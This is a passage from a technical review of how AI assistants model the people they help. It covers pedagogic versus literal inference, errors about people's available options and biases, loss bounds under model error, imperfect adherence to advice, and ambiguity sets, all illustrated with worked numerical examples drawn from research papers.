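Current language models tend to read intentions into what people leave unsaid. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave three models incomplete instructions from two speakers, one who expected the listener to fill the gaps from context and a literal one who didn't. With the literal speaker, even when feedback suggested that filling the gaps was a mistake, Claude still did so in 92.4% of cases, the same rate as with the first speaker, while GPT did so in 79% and Gemini in 70%.

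### Better predictions can give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic assistant a more accurate model of teachers, which blended the literal and pedagogic models. The blend predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either model alone, but it did not improve the assistant's inferences.

They use nine made-up observations to show that a better model can even make inference worse. To put their numbers in concrete terms, suppose that nine people each make one edit to a document. Three of them want it shorter and six want it more thorough. Two human models agree about the first group but not about the second:

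| Edit | People who want it shorter | Both models | People who want it thorough | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut | 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reword | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Add | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts the nine edits better. It gives them a combined probability of (2/3)⁶ · (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, four times Model 2's.

Suppose the assistant sees only the edits, starts with equal odds on the two goals, and has to infer what each person wants. Under both models, a cut or an addition reveals the goal, so only the three rewordings matter. Model 1 treats a rewording as equally likely from either group, so it assigns each person's true goal a probability of 1/2, or 1/8 = 0.125 for all three. Model 2 favours "thorough" by two to one, which is correct for two of the people and wrong for the third, so the probability is 2/3 · 2/3 · 1/3 = 4/27,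 or about 0.148. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many, which would reverse the result.) Model 2 is therefore better for inferring what people want, even though it is the worse predictor.

The example is a little less damning than it looks. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies perfectly and loses only because the assistant starts with equal odds, even though two-thirds of the people want a thorough document. Model 2's error happens to compensate for the wrong starting odds. If the assistant started with the correct odds of two to one, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 would score 0.128.

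A model of people can make poor predictions and still infer their goals well if its errors are about things unrelated to those goals. For example, a model that predicts font choices poorly can still infer goals well when fonts have nothing to do with them. In practice, accuracy in predicting behavior and accuracy in inferring goals often go together, as they did in the experiments by Hong and colleagues.

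### A newer case for assuming that people teach

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses a block-building game to argue for the pedagogic assistant. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds one block, then the robot adds another. An L-shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, while a wide shape needs both at the side. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

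Suppose the robot starts 90% confident that the person wants the L. Someone who wants the wide shape puts their block at the side. But someone who wants the L can start with either block, so a literal robot raises its probability for the wide shape only from 10% to 18%. It then puts its own block on top and completes an L, so the person can't get the wide shape whatever they do.

A pedagogic robot treats the first block as a code where "side" means the wide shape and "top" means the L. If the person uses the code, the robot builds the right shape whatever it believed at the start. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in any game where every goal has its own signal and sending a signal doesn't reduce the reward.

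The proof requires the person to know the robot's starting beliefs, work out how a literal, slightly erratic robot would respond to each action, and act on tiny differences in value. Someone who wants the L will probably get it from a literal robot whichever block they place first. If the literal robot they imagine has a β of 1, starting with the top block gains them only 0.2 points on average, and their own β must be about 15 for them to start there 95% of the time. If they imagine a more reliable robot, with a β of 5, the gain shrinks to 0.003 points and the β they need rises to about 880. Telling people the code would avoid most of this, but the assistant would then rely on their training rather than their reasoning.

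The paper acknowledges the concern about sensitivity to the human model. It replies that pedagogic robots respond more to what people do, and so give them more control, whether or not the model is accurate. But it includes no human participants, and it doesn't test what happens when the person isn't teaching. Its payoffs make that easy to work out. These are the average scores when the robot starts out 90% confident in the L:

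| | Person uses the code | Person doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogic robot | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Literal robot | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The ranking is the same as in 2019. When people who don't know the code want an L, they place their first block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then builds the wrong shape. This happens in 45% of all games, compared with 10% for the literal robot.

At these odds, the pedagogic robot does better on average only if more than 78% of people use the code. The 70% of teachers whom the pedagogic model described better in 2019 would not be enough. If the robot starts out only 80% confident in the L, the threshold falls to half, and below two-thirds confidence the two robots act identically. So the new result doesn't remove the brittleness, but it does show that when a robot assumes people are literal, those with unusual goals may be unable to communicate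 them.

### Options the person may not have had

The assistant also has to assume what else the person could have done, as with the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts. Freedman and colleagues sort errors about this by whether the assistant misses real options, adds imaginary ones or does both, and by whether the best option of all was really available. They ran 24 simulations of each class in gridworlds with lava, comparing the results with those of an assistant that knew the person's real options:

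| Class | Error in the assumed options | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Some imaginary | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some imaginary | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Some imaginary | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some missing, some imaginary | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors didn't change what the assistant did. B3 has a high average because of a few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

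Swapping the real and assumed options turns A1 into A2 and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both versions are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set of options.

In B3, the assistant can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The assistant's model omits the worse route and includes several shorter, safer ones that the person couldn't take. The person's route is the longest in that model and has the most lava, so the assistant infers that the person likes long walks and lava.

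Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people have many options, since a set that includes every option they really have can't fall into B3. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming that people have few. Their example is someone who uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the best they can do with these controls is spill three-quarters of the coffee.

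Suppose the robot initially thinks the person is equally likely to want to keep the coffee or spill it. All the coffee is worth one point, and β is 5. If the robot assumes that the person could have spilled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, it becomes 92% confident that they wanted to spill it. If it assumes that they could only have spilled 75% or 100%, it becomes 78% confident that they wanted to keep it. Assuming the longer list is an error of class B2, because the list includes every option the person really had, but the robot still learns the opposite of the truth.

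Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if people always choose the best option they have, the worst case is better when an assistant underestimates their options than when it overestimates them. The best option in the full set is also the best in any smaller set that contains it, so an assistant that underestimates people's options never rules out the true reward function. At worst, it assumes that the person's choice was the only option, so every reward function explains it equally well and the assistant learns nothing. But if the assistant assumes options the person doesn't have, one of them may be better than the person's choice. The assistant then rules out the true reward function and can become certain of something false.

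The guarantee weakens when people make mistakes. If an able user emptying the cup into a sink stops by mistake with a quarter of the coffee left, the robot with the short list will again assign a 78% probability that they wanted to keep that coffee.

A robot also can't find out people's options just by waiting, because people seldom demonstrate their bad ones. If someone with a β of 5 can either tilt the cup or flip it over, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from the demonstrations by adding small random errors, using fewer joystick commands or holding each command for longer.

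The researchers tested this with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to show a robot arm how to drop rubbish into a bin, stack a marker and carry coffee. The robot inferred what the students wanted more accurately when it compared their demonstrations with these simpler and clumsier versions than when it assumed that the students could have made any movement. It also moved better, and the students preferred it. But the researchers had designed all three tasks so that nobody could demonstrate what they wanted, the situation that suits the method best.

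The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. The worst class, B3, can occur only when the assumed set both misses real options and adds imaginary ones. A designer can avoid it by including everything the person could possibly do, or by including only what they can certainly do. The second approach also rules out B2, so it is safer when people have limited skill or awkward controls. However, the assistant learns somewhat less this way, and the approach works only if the designer can tell what people can certainly do.

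An assistant can still become overconfident if its list of the options people have is too short. This tended to happen in simulations by Freedman and colleagues. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it can't happen when people are perfectly rational, but it can under the Boltzmann model, where leaving out an option that counted against only one of the possible goals makes that goal look more likely than it should.

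### Biases that the assistant knows about

Assuming that people are less capable does no more than limit the damage from a wrong model. Chan and colleagues show that an assistant with the right model can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

In one simulation, a driver wants to move into a lane with slower cars, and the assistant has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge in much the same way whatever their weight, so their driving reveals almost nothing about it. Drivers who plan only three or five steps ahead swerve off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and merge if they don't.

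| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained (maximum 1.386) | Typical probability given to the true weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.696 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.562 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.004 | 25% |

With four possible weights, guessing would give 25%. (The "typical" probability is a geometric mean.) Chan and colleagues found similar effects in small random MDPs. Every bias they tried there, except a distorted sense of gains and losses, had some strength at which it made the person's goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

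The assistant in the driving simulation had an exact model of how far ahead the driver planned. When Chan and colleagues had it assume Boltzmann rationality instead, short-sighted people could mislead it so badly that ignoring their behaviour would have worked better. In their gridworld example, a person heads for a small nearby prize because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one.

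In a simplified version, the near prize is worth 1, and the assistant thinks the far one is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 4 to the person. Its true value is 4, but the person doesn't see it and takes the near one. An assistant that knows the person doesn't see the far prize learns nothing about its value from this choice, so it still puts the probability that it's worth 4 at 50%. If the assistant instead assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, that probability falls to 7%. With a β of 10, the value Chan and colleagues used in their comparison, it falls to less than one in a trillion.

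A lower β limits the harm here as well. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that fitting β to data reduced regret when simulated people were short-sighted but not when they were over-optimistic. Even where fitting helped, the assistant often did much worse than one that knew the actual bias.

The assistant may not need to know a person's bias precisely. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness also helped, such as assuming that a person discounts the future too steeply when they actually plan only a few steps ahead, or the reverse.

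Someone still has to identify the right kind of bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019), Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how people plan, without telling it which biases to look for. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated planning, and that approximation reduced performance far more than the learning improved it. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, assistants would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

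## How much help is lost when the model is wrong

A wrong belief about a person costs them nothing unless it changes what the assistant does. In the running example, the assistant can make a small fix worth 4, or a suggestion worth 10 if the person follows it correctly and −5 if they misread it. If the person follows suggestions correctly with probability p, the suggestion is worth

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

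This equals 4 when p = 0.6. The assistant believes that p is 0.8, so it makes the suggestion, which is the right choice whenever the true p is above 0.6. The tolerated error is therefore 0.2 in probability. In L1 distance it is 0.4, because the assistant is wrong by 0.2 about misreadings too. In KL divergence it is

0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.2) ≈ 0.105

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

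Past the break-even point, the loss grows steadily. If the true p is 0.5, the suggestion is worth only 2.5, so the person loses 1.5 each time the assistant makes it. If p is higher than the assistant thinks, the person loses nothing, however large the error.

The tolerated error is the lead the assistant expects its choice to have, divided by how fast that lead shrinks as the model gets worse. Here it is 3 / 15 = 0.2. If the fix were worth 6.7, the lead would be only 0.3 and the tolerated error 0.02. But when a decision is close, a small error also causes little loss, and in a single choice like this one the loss can't exceed 15 times the error in p.

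### Errors over many decisions

If the assistant faces the same choice every day and each day is separate, the total loss is the discounted sum of the daily losses. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, losing 1.5 a day adds up to 1.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 15.

The damage can be much greater when the person's reaction changes what happens next. Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, describe each person by a type, which determines what they want and how they act. As in De Peuter and Kaski's model, the assistant's transition probabilities depend on the person's policy, so an assistant that is wrong about the person also mispredicts the results of its own actions.

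Suppose a person who misreads a suggestion also stops using the assistant permanently. An assistant that keeps making suggestions until this happens earns a total of (15p − 5) / (1 − γp), while one that only makes fixes earns 4 / (1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Total from fixes | Break-even p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (a single decision) | 4 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 0.985 |

An assistant with γ = 0.9 that believes p is 0.9 expects 44.7 points from making suggestions, so it makes them. If p is really 0.8, suggestions yield 25, and the person loses 15 of the 40 points they could have had. The same error in a single decision would have lost the person no points.

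Most bounds on the loss include the factor 1 / (1 − γ)². One 1 / (1 − γ) is the discounted number of steps, and the person can react unexpectedly at any of them. The other arises because each unexpected reaction can spoil everything that follows, which is worth up to 1 / (1 − γ) times the largest reward for one step. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 100.

### A person with false beliefs about the world

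*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies an assistant that knows how the world works and a person who doesn't. Both want the same thing, and both act. The assistant commits to a policy, and the person responds with whatever seems best given their own beliefs.

Their main example is a self-driving car whose owner can take over. With made-up numbers, suppose the owner greatly overestimates the risk of an accident in the faster lanes:

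| Lane | True value | Value the owner expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 10 | 2 |
| Middle | 9 | 5 |
| Slow | 6 | 6 |

Taking over and moving to the slow lane takes the owner 2 points of effort, so they do it whenever they expect less than 4 from the car's choice. A naive assistant, which assumes that the owner shares its beliefs, picks the fast lane, so the owner takes over and the result is worth 4. An assistant that adopts the owner's false beliefs picks the slow lane and gets 6. One that knows the owner's beliefs without sharing them picks the middle lane, which the owner barely accepts, and gets 9.

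Dimitrakakis and colleagues' two simulations showed the same pattern. In one, the car drove on a multi-lane highway. In the other, the assistant and the person looked for food on a 5-by-5 grid while maintaining a shelter that might collapse. Assistants that knew the person's false beliefs did considerably better than the naive one. When the penalty for taking over was small, the naive assistant did even worse than one that adopted the false beliefs, because people kept overriding it and incurring the penalty. When the penalty was large, people tolerated more of the naive assistant's actions, and it came close to the best possible result.

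These assistants knew exactly what the person believed. In the lane example, if the owner expects 3.9 from the middle lane but the assistant thinks they expect 5, the owner will take over there as well. The result is again worth 4, less than if the assistant had driven in the slow lane from the start. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier working paper, reports that in simulations an assistant could be useful without accurate beliefs about the person. That is plausible, but how inaccurate the beliefs can be before the assistant stops being useful depends on how close the person is to taking over.

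### How soon the guarantees run out

Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove a limit on how much the naive assistant can lose. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, its result falls short of the best joint policy by at most

2γ / (1 − γ)² · D

where D is the largest L1 distance, over all states and actions, between the true transition probabilities and the ones the person believes in. The factor of 2 arises because the person's beliefs can make the chosen course of action look better than it is and the best one look worse.

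With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 180, while the total reward can't exceed 10. The bound is therefore uninformative once D exceeds 0.056, which for an event with two outcomes is an error of less than three percentage points. A more careful version of the argument halves the multiplier, but this raises the threshold only to 0.11. Two of the three reviewers for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, complained that they couldn't tell how tight or informative its bounds were.

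The paper's second bound is more useful because it takes into account how much the person's actions matter. It defines a person's influence in a state as the largest L1 distance between the distributions of the next state that they can produce by changing their action. Influence is 0 if nothing they do makes a difference and at most 2. The loss is then at most

γ / (1 − γ)² · (L1 distance between expected and actual behaviour) · influence

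where the last two factors come from the state in which their product is largest. If both the expected and the actual response are deterministic, the L1 distance is 2 wherever they differ. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then informative only if the person's influence is below 0.056 in every such state.

Ghosh and colleagues obtain a similar bound for an assistant that mistakes the person's type by a distance ε and plans for the wrong one. It loses at most

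ε · α · r_max / (1 − γ) + influence · √(2βε) · r_max / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest reward for one step. The smoothness constants α and β limit how fast the rewards and the person's behaviour, respectively, can change with the person's type. The KL divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour is at most βε, so the L1 distance between them is at most √(2βε).

The first term should be twice what the paper prints. If the assistant undervalues one option and overvalues another by the same amount, it can lose twice that amount by choosing the second, even when the person's actions have no influence.

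To compare the bounds, suppose γ is 0.9 and r_max is 1. As in the earlier example, the assistant expects the person to follow suggestions 80% of the time, but they actually follow 70%. The L1 distance between the predicted and actual behavior is then 0.2, and the KL divergence is 0.028. The assistant is right about the rewards.

| Person's influence | Largest loss, Dimitrakakis and colleagues | Largest loss, Ghosh and colleagues |
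| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 36 | 47 |
| 1 | 18 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Only 10 points are available, so the first two rows give no guarantee. In the last row, the assistant is guaranteed to keep at least 97% of the points. With γ = 0.99, influence must be about ten times lower for the same percentage guarantee.

Low influence is realistic for an assistant that does most of the work itself, but not for one that only gives advice.

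Dimitrakakis and colleagues also ask how much an assistant gains from knowing the person's false beliefs. It can never do worse, since it could still act naively. To do better, it could switch to the best reply to what the person actually does, but the person might then change their behaviour too. The assistant therefore moves only part of the way, so that the person has no reason to change. This gains at least

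Δ − K · d + (δ / 2) · (d / d′), with K = γ / (1 − γ)²

Δ is the gain from a full switch if the person carried on as before. d is the size of the switch weighted by the assistant's real influence, and d′ is its size weighted by the influence the person thinks the assistant has. δ is how much better the person thinks their current behaviour is than any alternative.

By the paper's results, Δ is never more than K · d, so only the last term can make the guarantee positive. That term is largest when people are firmly attached to what they are doing and underestimate how much the assistant's actions matter. The assistant may also gain in other cases, but this formula can't guarantee it.

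### One policy for everyone, or a pool of them

An assistant that doesn't know a person's type could look for one policy that works tolerably for everyone. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly. For example, suppose one type of person gets a point each time the assistant opens the left door, and another type each time it opens the right one. No fixed policy can serve both types better than choosing at random, which loses 5 of 10 points with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 50 of 100 with γ = 0.99. If people's own actions reveal which door they want, an assistant that watches them can soon stop losing points.

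Their alternative, AdaptPool, prepares a pool of policies in advance, each the best response to one type of person. It estimates the type from the person's actions and uses the policy for the nearest type in the pool. The error ε in the bound is then at most the gap between types in the pool plus the error in the estimate.

The researchers tested AdaptPool in a game on a 5-by-5 grid with two kinds of fruit, each worth between −1 and 1 to the person. The assistant collected fruit for the person but lost points for getting in their way. Across 441 types of simulated people, AdaptPool did much better in the worst case than two fixed policies, one chosen for the worst case and one for the average. Under both fixed policies, the assistant avoided the person and all the fruit, so it didn't help people who liked fruit. AdaptPool worked better with a finer pool than with a coarse one.

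The bound doesn't explain any of this success. A simulated person who chooses a different direction usually ends up in a different square, so their influence, as the paper defines it, is about 1.6. With the game's γ of 0.99, the bound guarantees nothing once the KL divergence exceeds about 0.00002, which is roughly the divergence between following a suggestion 80% of the time and following it 79.75% of the time.

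AdaptPool sometimes estimated a person's type badly, mostly when different types behaved alike, but it still did much better than the fixed policies. However, the simulated people behaved as its model assumed and ignored the assistant. The experiment is good evidence that adapting to people of an unknown type helps, but it doesn't test what happens when someone fits none of the types.

### Advice that people only partly follow

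Advice that would be best if people always followed it can leave them worse off than no advice if they sometimes ignore it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example that could describe a new medical treatment. Current practice leads to a good outcome. The new treatment leads to the same outcome plus a small benefit, but only if the doctor also follows the advice on the next step. If the doctor returns to old habits at that step, the result is a permanent bad outcome.

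With γ = 0.9, current practice is worth 8.1, and the new treatment is worth 8.19 if the doctor follows all the advice. If the doctor follows each piece of advice with 90% probability, the result is worth only 6.72. Giving advice is better than giving none only if the doctor follows it more than 99.4% of the time. As γ approaches 1, the possible loss grows without limit at any adherence level below 100%.

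A model can always be somewhat wrong about how often people follow advice and still produce the best advice, because the best advice changes only at certain adherence levels. In a standard machine-maintenance problem where operators never repair anything when they ignore the advice, advice that assumes full adherence remains the best as long as they follow it at least 88% of the time. Below that level, it loses up to 13.34% of the achievable value.

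How much error the assistant can tolerate depends heavily on what people do instead. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show this with a simplified treatment problem, in which the ideal advice is a low dose for mild illness and a high dose for severe illness:

| Dose when people ignore the advice | Adherence at which the ideal advice is still best | Largest loss from giving it anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
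| Always low | 82% or more | 6.52% |
| Always medium | 51% or more | 0.97% |
| Always high | 20% or more | Close to 0% |

People who always take the high dose already do the right thing when they are severely ill, so it matters little whether they listen to the assistant then. An assistant that knows people's habits may therefore not need to estimate precisely how often they follow its advice.

If each decision affects only the immediate reward, the best advice is the same at every adherence level, because people who ignore advice do the same thing whatever the advice was. The suggestion in the running example is different because the assistant has an alternative that doesn't depend on the person.

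Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that when the assistant has only a range for the adherence level, planning for the lowest level in the range gives the best guarantee. In this simple case of robust planning, the designer needs only a correct lower limit. The resulting advice never does worse than current practice, though it may be too cautious for people who follow it more often.

A single adherence level is a crude model of a person. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) lets a person's response depend on both the advice and the situation, such as a driver's response to a recommended acceleration. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), the advice also changes how much patients follow later. Too many demands wear them out, so it can be worth asking for less today to keep them engaged. But these richer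 models can be wrong in more ways. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet warn that any rule for how adherence changes over time may be misspecified. They also point out that when the advice matches what someone would have done anyway, their action doesn't show whether they followed it.

### Information that people misuse

People can also take an assistant's information seriously and be worse off for it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the benefit of giving someone an AI system's signal, such as a predicted diagnosis, into two parts:

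actual benefit = benefit if the person used the signal perfectly − cost of misuse

The equation holds for squared error and a family of similar measures of loss. If people were perfectly rational, the second term would be zero and sharing more information could never hurt. An assistant that assumes people are perfectly rational will always share the information it has.

The paper calculates how much help people lose when they treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own but it isn't. For example, a doctor who has studied an X-ray might count the AI's reading of the same X-ray as separate evidence. The important quantity is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

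If the overlap is below one half, the signal always helps, however weak the AI is, so an assistant that wrongly assumes people are rational would still be right to share it. Above one half, a weak AI's signal increases the person's expected error. Suppose the overlap is 67%, and the person's own evidence is as precise as their initial belief. If the AI's signal is 30% as precise as the person's evidence, perfect use would reduce the expected squared error by about 2%, but double-counting adds 4%, so the person does better without the signal. If the signal is as precise as the person's evidence, perfect use would reduce the error by 9.0% and double-counting adds 5.4%, for a net reduction of 3.6%.

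These figures come from a mathematical model, so the threshold of one half may not hold for real doctors, who can also make other mistakes. The safer, more general conclusion is that an assistant can be right about the facts and still do harm if it is wrong about how people will combine its information with their own.

### Equal errors with unequal costs

*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) directly measures how much different errors reduce the benefit of assistance. The assistant chooses which medical test results a doctor sees, and the doctor uses them to estimate the results of the other tests. The doctor also gradually learns how much weight to give each test, but only by seeing its results.

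An assistant that ignores this learning might show the most informative tests every time. Guan and colleagues prove that any fixed choice can do arbitrarily badly when test results are correlated, because the doctor never learns how to weigh the missing tests but still relies on guesses about their results. The best assistant varies the tests at first and settles on a fixed set later. In simulations where the doctor could see only one of two tests at a time, the best fixed choice achieved 93% of the possible performance at a correlation of 0.5 and 53% at 0.99.

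They then gave the assistant a wrong value for one part of its model at a time, in a case where the true correlation was 0.8. A 50% error in how fast the doctor learns reduced performance by only 1.5%. The same error in the correlation that the assistant used to calculate the doctor's expected losses reduced it by 9.4%, and in the rule the doctor uses to estimate missing results, by 19.0%. With 10% errors, the assistant kept at least 98.4% of its performance on average, whichever part was wrong.

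The last two errors were often smaller than 50% because the researchers capped the values at 1, the maximum for a correlation. A true correlation of 0.8, for example, could be overestimated by at most 25%. The true gap between these errors and the harmless one about learning speed may therefore be larger than measured. The experiment also covers only one simulated doctor with two medical tests. Still, a designer with limited data on real doctors would do better to study how they fill in missing results than how fast they learn.

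## Ambiguity sets over human behaviour

The assistant in the running example relies on a single number, the 0.8 probability that people follow its suggestion correctly. A designer who doubts that number can give the assistant a range instead, such as 0.7 to 0.9. This range is a simple ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, review the mathematics of decisions made with such sets. The standard rule is to choose the action whose worst case is best:

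max over actions a of min over p in U of Σ p(y) · value(a, y)

Here U is the ambiguity set, and p gives the probability of each response y the person might make. With the range 0.7 to 0.9, the worst case for the suggestion is 0.7. It is then worth 5.5, which still beats the safe fix at 4. (A designer can also combine a set with other criteria, such as regret.)

One reason for this caution is that an assistant choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to choose one it has overvalued. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. How well an ambiguity set protects against it depends on which human behaviours the set includes.

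### Intervals and balls around a best guess

The simplest sets put an interval on one parameter of the human model, such as the Boltzmann model's β:

U = {π_β : β_low ≤ β ≤ β_high}

In a Boltzmann model, if one option is worth 1 point more than another, an interval for β from 0.5 to 3 covers people who pick the better option between 62% and 95% of the time. Such a set is easy to understand and needs little data, but it assumes the rest of the model is correct. No interval of positive β values covers people who usually pick the worse option, as most people do in the Linda problem.

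An L1 ball drops the assumption about the form of people's behaviour. It contains every distribution p within a distance r of the nominal model q:

U = {p : Σ |p(y) − q(y)| ≤ r}

The worst-case person in this set moves r/2 of the probability from the best response to the worst. Kuhn and colleagues use half the L1 distance, called total variation, and relate it to contaminated data, in which some observations come from an arbitrary source. A ball with r = 0.2 therefore covers the case where one response in ten comes from someone else, such as a child who has picked up the tablet.

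The drawback is that the ball admits any behaviour, however strange. Suppose that people could also react to a suggestion by deleting the whole section, which is worth −50, and that the nominal model gives this a probability of zero. With r = 0.2, the worst case for the suggestion is now

0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−50) = 1

and the assistant makes the safe fix. The largest radius at which it would still make the suggestion has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1.

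A KL ball, U = {p : KL(p‖q) ≤ r}, does not account for this danger. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (2024) describes it as a common choice when the true set is unknown. The worst-case distribution in the ball multiplies each probability under the nominal model q by a factor that grows exponentially as the response gets worse. Since zero times any factor is zero, a KL ball of any finite radius excludes every action to which q assigns zero probability.

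This is especially risky when the nominal model is taken directly from a small sample. If ten out of ten testers follow the suggestion, a KL ball around that result contains only people who never misread it. A designer can avoid this by giving every conceivable action some probability in the nominal model. For example, if the model assigns 79% to following, 20% to misreading and 1% to deleting, a ball of radius 0.028 includes people who delete the section 3.4% of the time. The suggestion's worst-case value is then 4.2, barely better than the fix.

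Another solution is to swap the two distributions and require KL(q‖p) ≤ r. Kuhn and colleagues call this a likelihood set because, when q is the observed frequencies, it contains the distributions that make the data sufficiently likely. The set allows a total probability of up to 1 − e^(−r) on actions that have zero probability under the nominal model, but it excludes anyone who never takes some action that has positive probability under that model.

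All these sets ignore how similar two actions are. A Wasserstein ball accounts for similarity by measuring how far probability must move. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. A ball of radius 3 pixels covers people whose clicks land, on average, up to 3 pixels from where the model predicts, even in places where it predicts no clicks. If moving a click by one pixel changes the value of the outcome by at most 0.1, the worst case is at most 0.3 below the nominal value.

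The difficulty is choosing a distance that reflects consequences. A click 5 pixels off may hit "Delete" instead of "Save".

The table below compares the sets in the deletion example. Each set is just large enough to include a person who follows the suggestion 70% of the time and otherwise misreads it. For the Wasserstein balls, following and misreading are one unit apart.

| Set | Worst-case value of the suggestion | Assistant's choice |
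| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval, 0.7 to 0.9, no deletion | 5.5 | Suggest |
| KL ball, radius 0.028 | 5.5 | Suggest |
| Likelihood set, radius 0.026 | 5.2 | Suggest |
| L1 ball, radius 0.2 | 1.0 | Fix |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.1, deletion 5 units from the other responses | 5.5 | Suggest |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.1, deletion 1 unit from the other responses | 1.0 | Fix |

The choice between these sets is therefore largely a judgement about which unexpected actions to take seriously.

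The radius of the set also matters. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) analyses how a language model's choices change as the set grows around a learned estimate of how much people like each possible reply. With a very small radius, the model almost always gives the reply with the highest estimate. As the radius grows, it spreads its choices over the closest competitors and then over weaker ones. By the paper's formula, when the estimates for two replies differ by one point and the radius is 10, the model has only a 55% chance of choosing the higher-rated one. An assistant with too large a set therefore ignores most of what it has learned about people.

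### Lists of types and observed statistics

A designer can also list the kinds of people the assistant might meet, U = {π₁, …, π_k}. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) gives a robot a list of possible goals, such as dishes to cook, and several policies a person might use to pursue each one. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) also lists human policies, but assigns each a probability and minimises the expected cost instead of the worst-case cost.

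Each type on a list can describe a realistic person who behaves consistently across situations, but the worst case depends on which types are listed. If the types follow the suggestion 95%, 80% and 50% of the time, the suggestion is worth only 2.5 in the worst case, so the assistant makes the fix. Without the 50% type, it would make the suggestion. A list also doesn't protect people who match none of its types or who switch between them. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans*, for instance, assumes that a person keeps the same goal throughout an interaction.

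If a designer knows only some averages of people's behaviour, the set can include everyone who matches them:

U = {p : average of f(y) under p = observed average of f(y)}

The function f specifies the statistic. Suppose people take 2 seconds on average to complete a task. The set then includes a distribution in which they take 10 seconds or more 20% of the time, the highest probability possible with that average. If the standard deviation is also known to be 1 second, 10 seconds is eight standard deviations above the average, so Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of taking that long to 1.6%.

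These sets need few assumptions, but very different behaviour can produce the same averages. Kuhn and colleagues point out that such a set therefore doesn't shrink to the true behaviour even when the averages are known exactly.

*The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) suggests a way to shrink sets of models that fit the data but seem too broad. A retail chain wants to recommend products to one of its shops, but it knows only what customers bought from the few selections the shop has offered. Many models of customers' choices fit those sales. Under some of them, the shop manager's past selections were terrible, which seems unlikely because the manager knows the customers. If the best past selection earned 21 dollars per customer, the chain could drop every model under which another selection would earn more than, say, 25 dollars.

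People may find it hard to name such a limit, so Sturt's method calculates the guarantee for every possible limit and lets them judge which are plausible. In a small numerical example, it found new selections that in the worst case would do only slightly worse than the best past selection, and would certainly do better if that past selection was close to optimal. The improvement is guaranteed only if the belief about the manager is right, but the weaker guarantee holds regardless.

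### Helping people point at a target

*A Minimax Robust Approach for Learning to Assist Users with Pointing Tasks* (Behpour and Ziebart, 2015) uses an ambiguity set based on observed statistics to design help for people whose motor impairments make it hard to use a cursor. In each task, the user has to select one of several targets of random size and position. The assistant chooses where the cursor starts without knowing which target the user needs.

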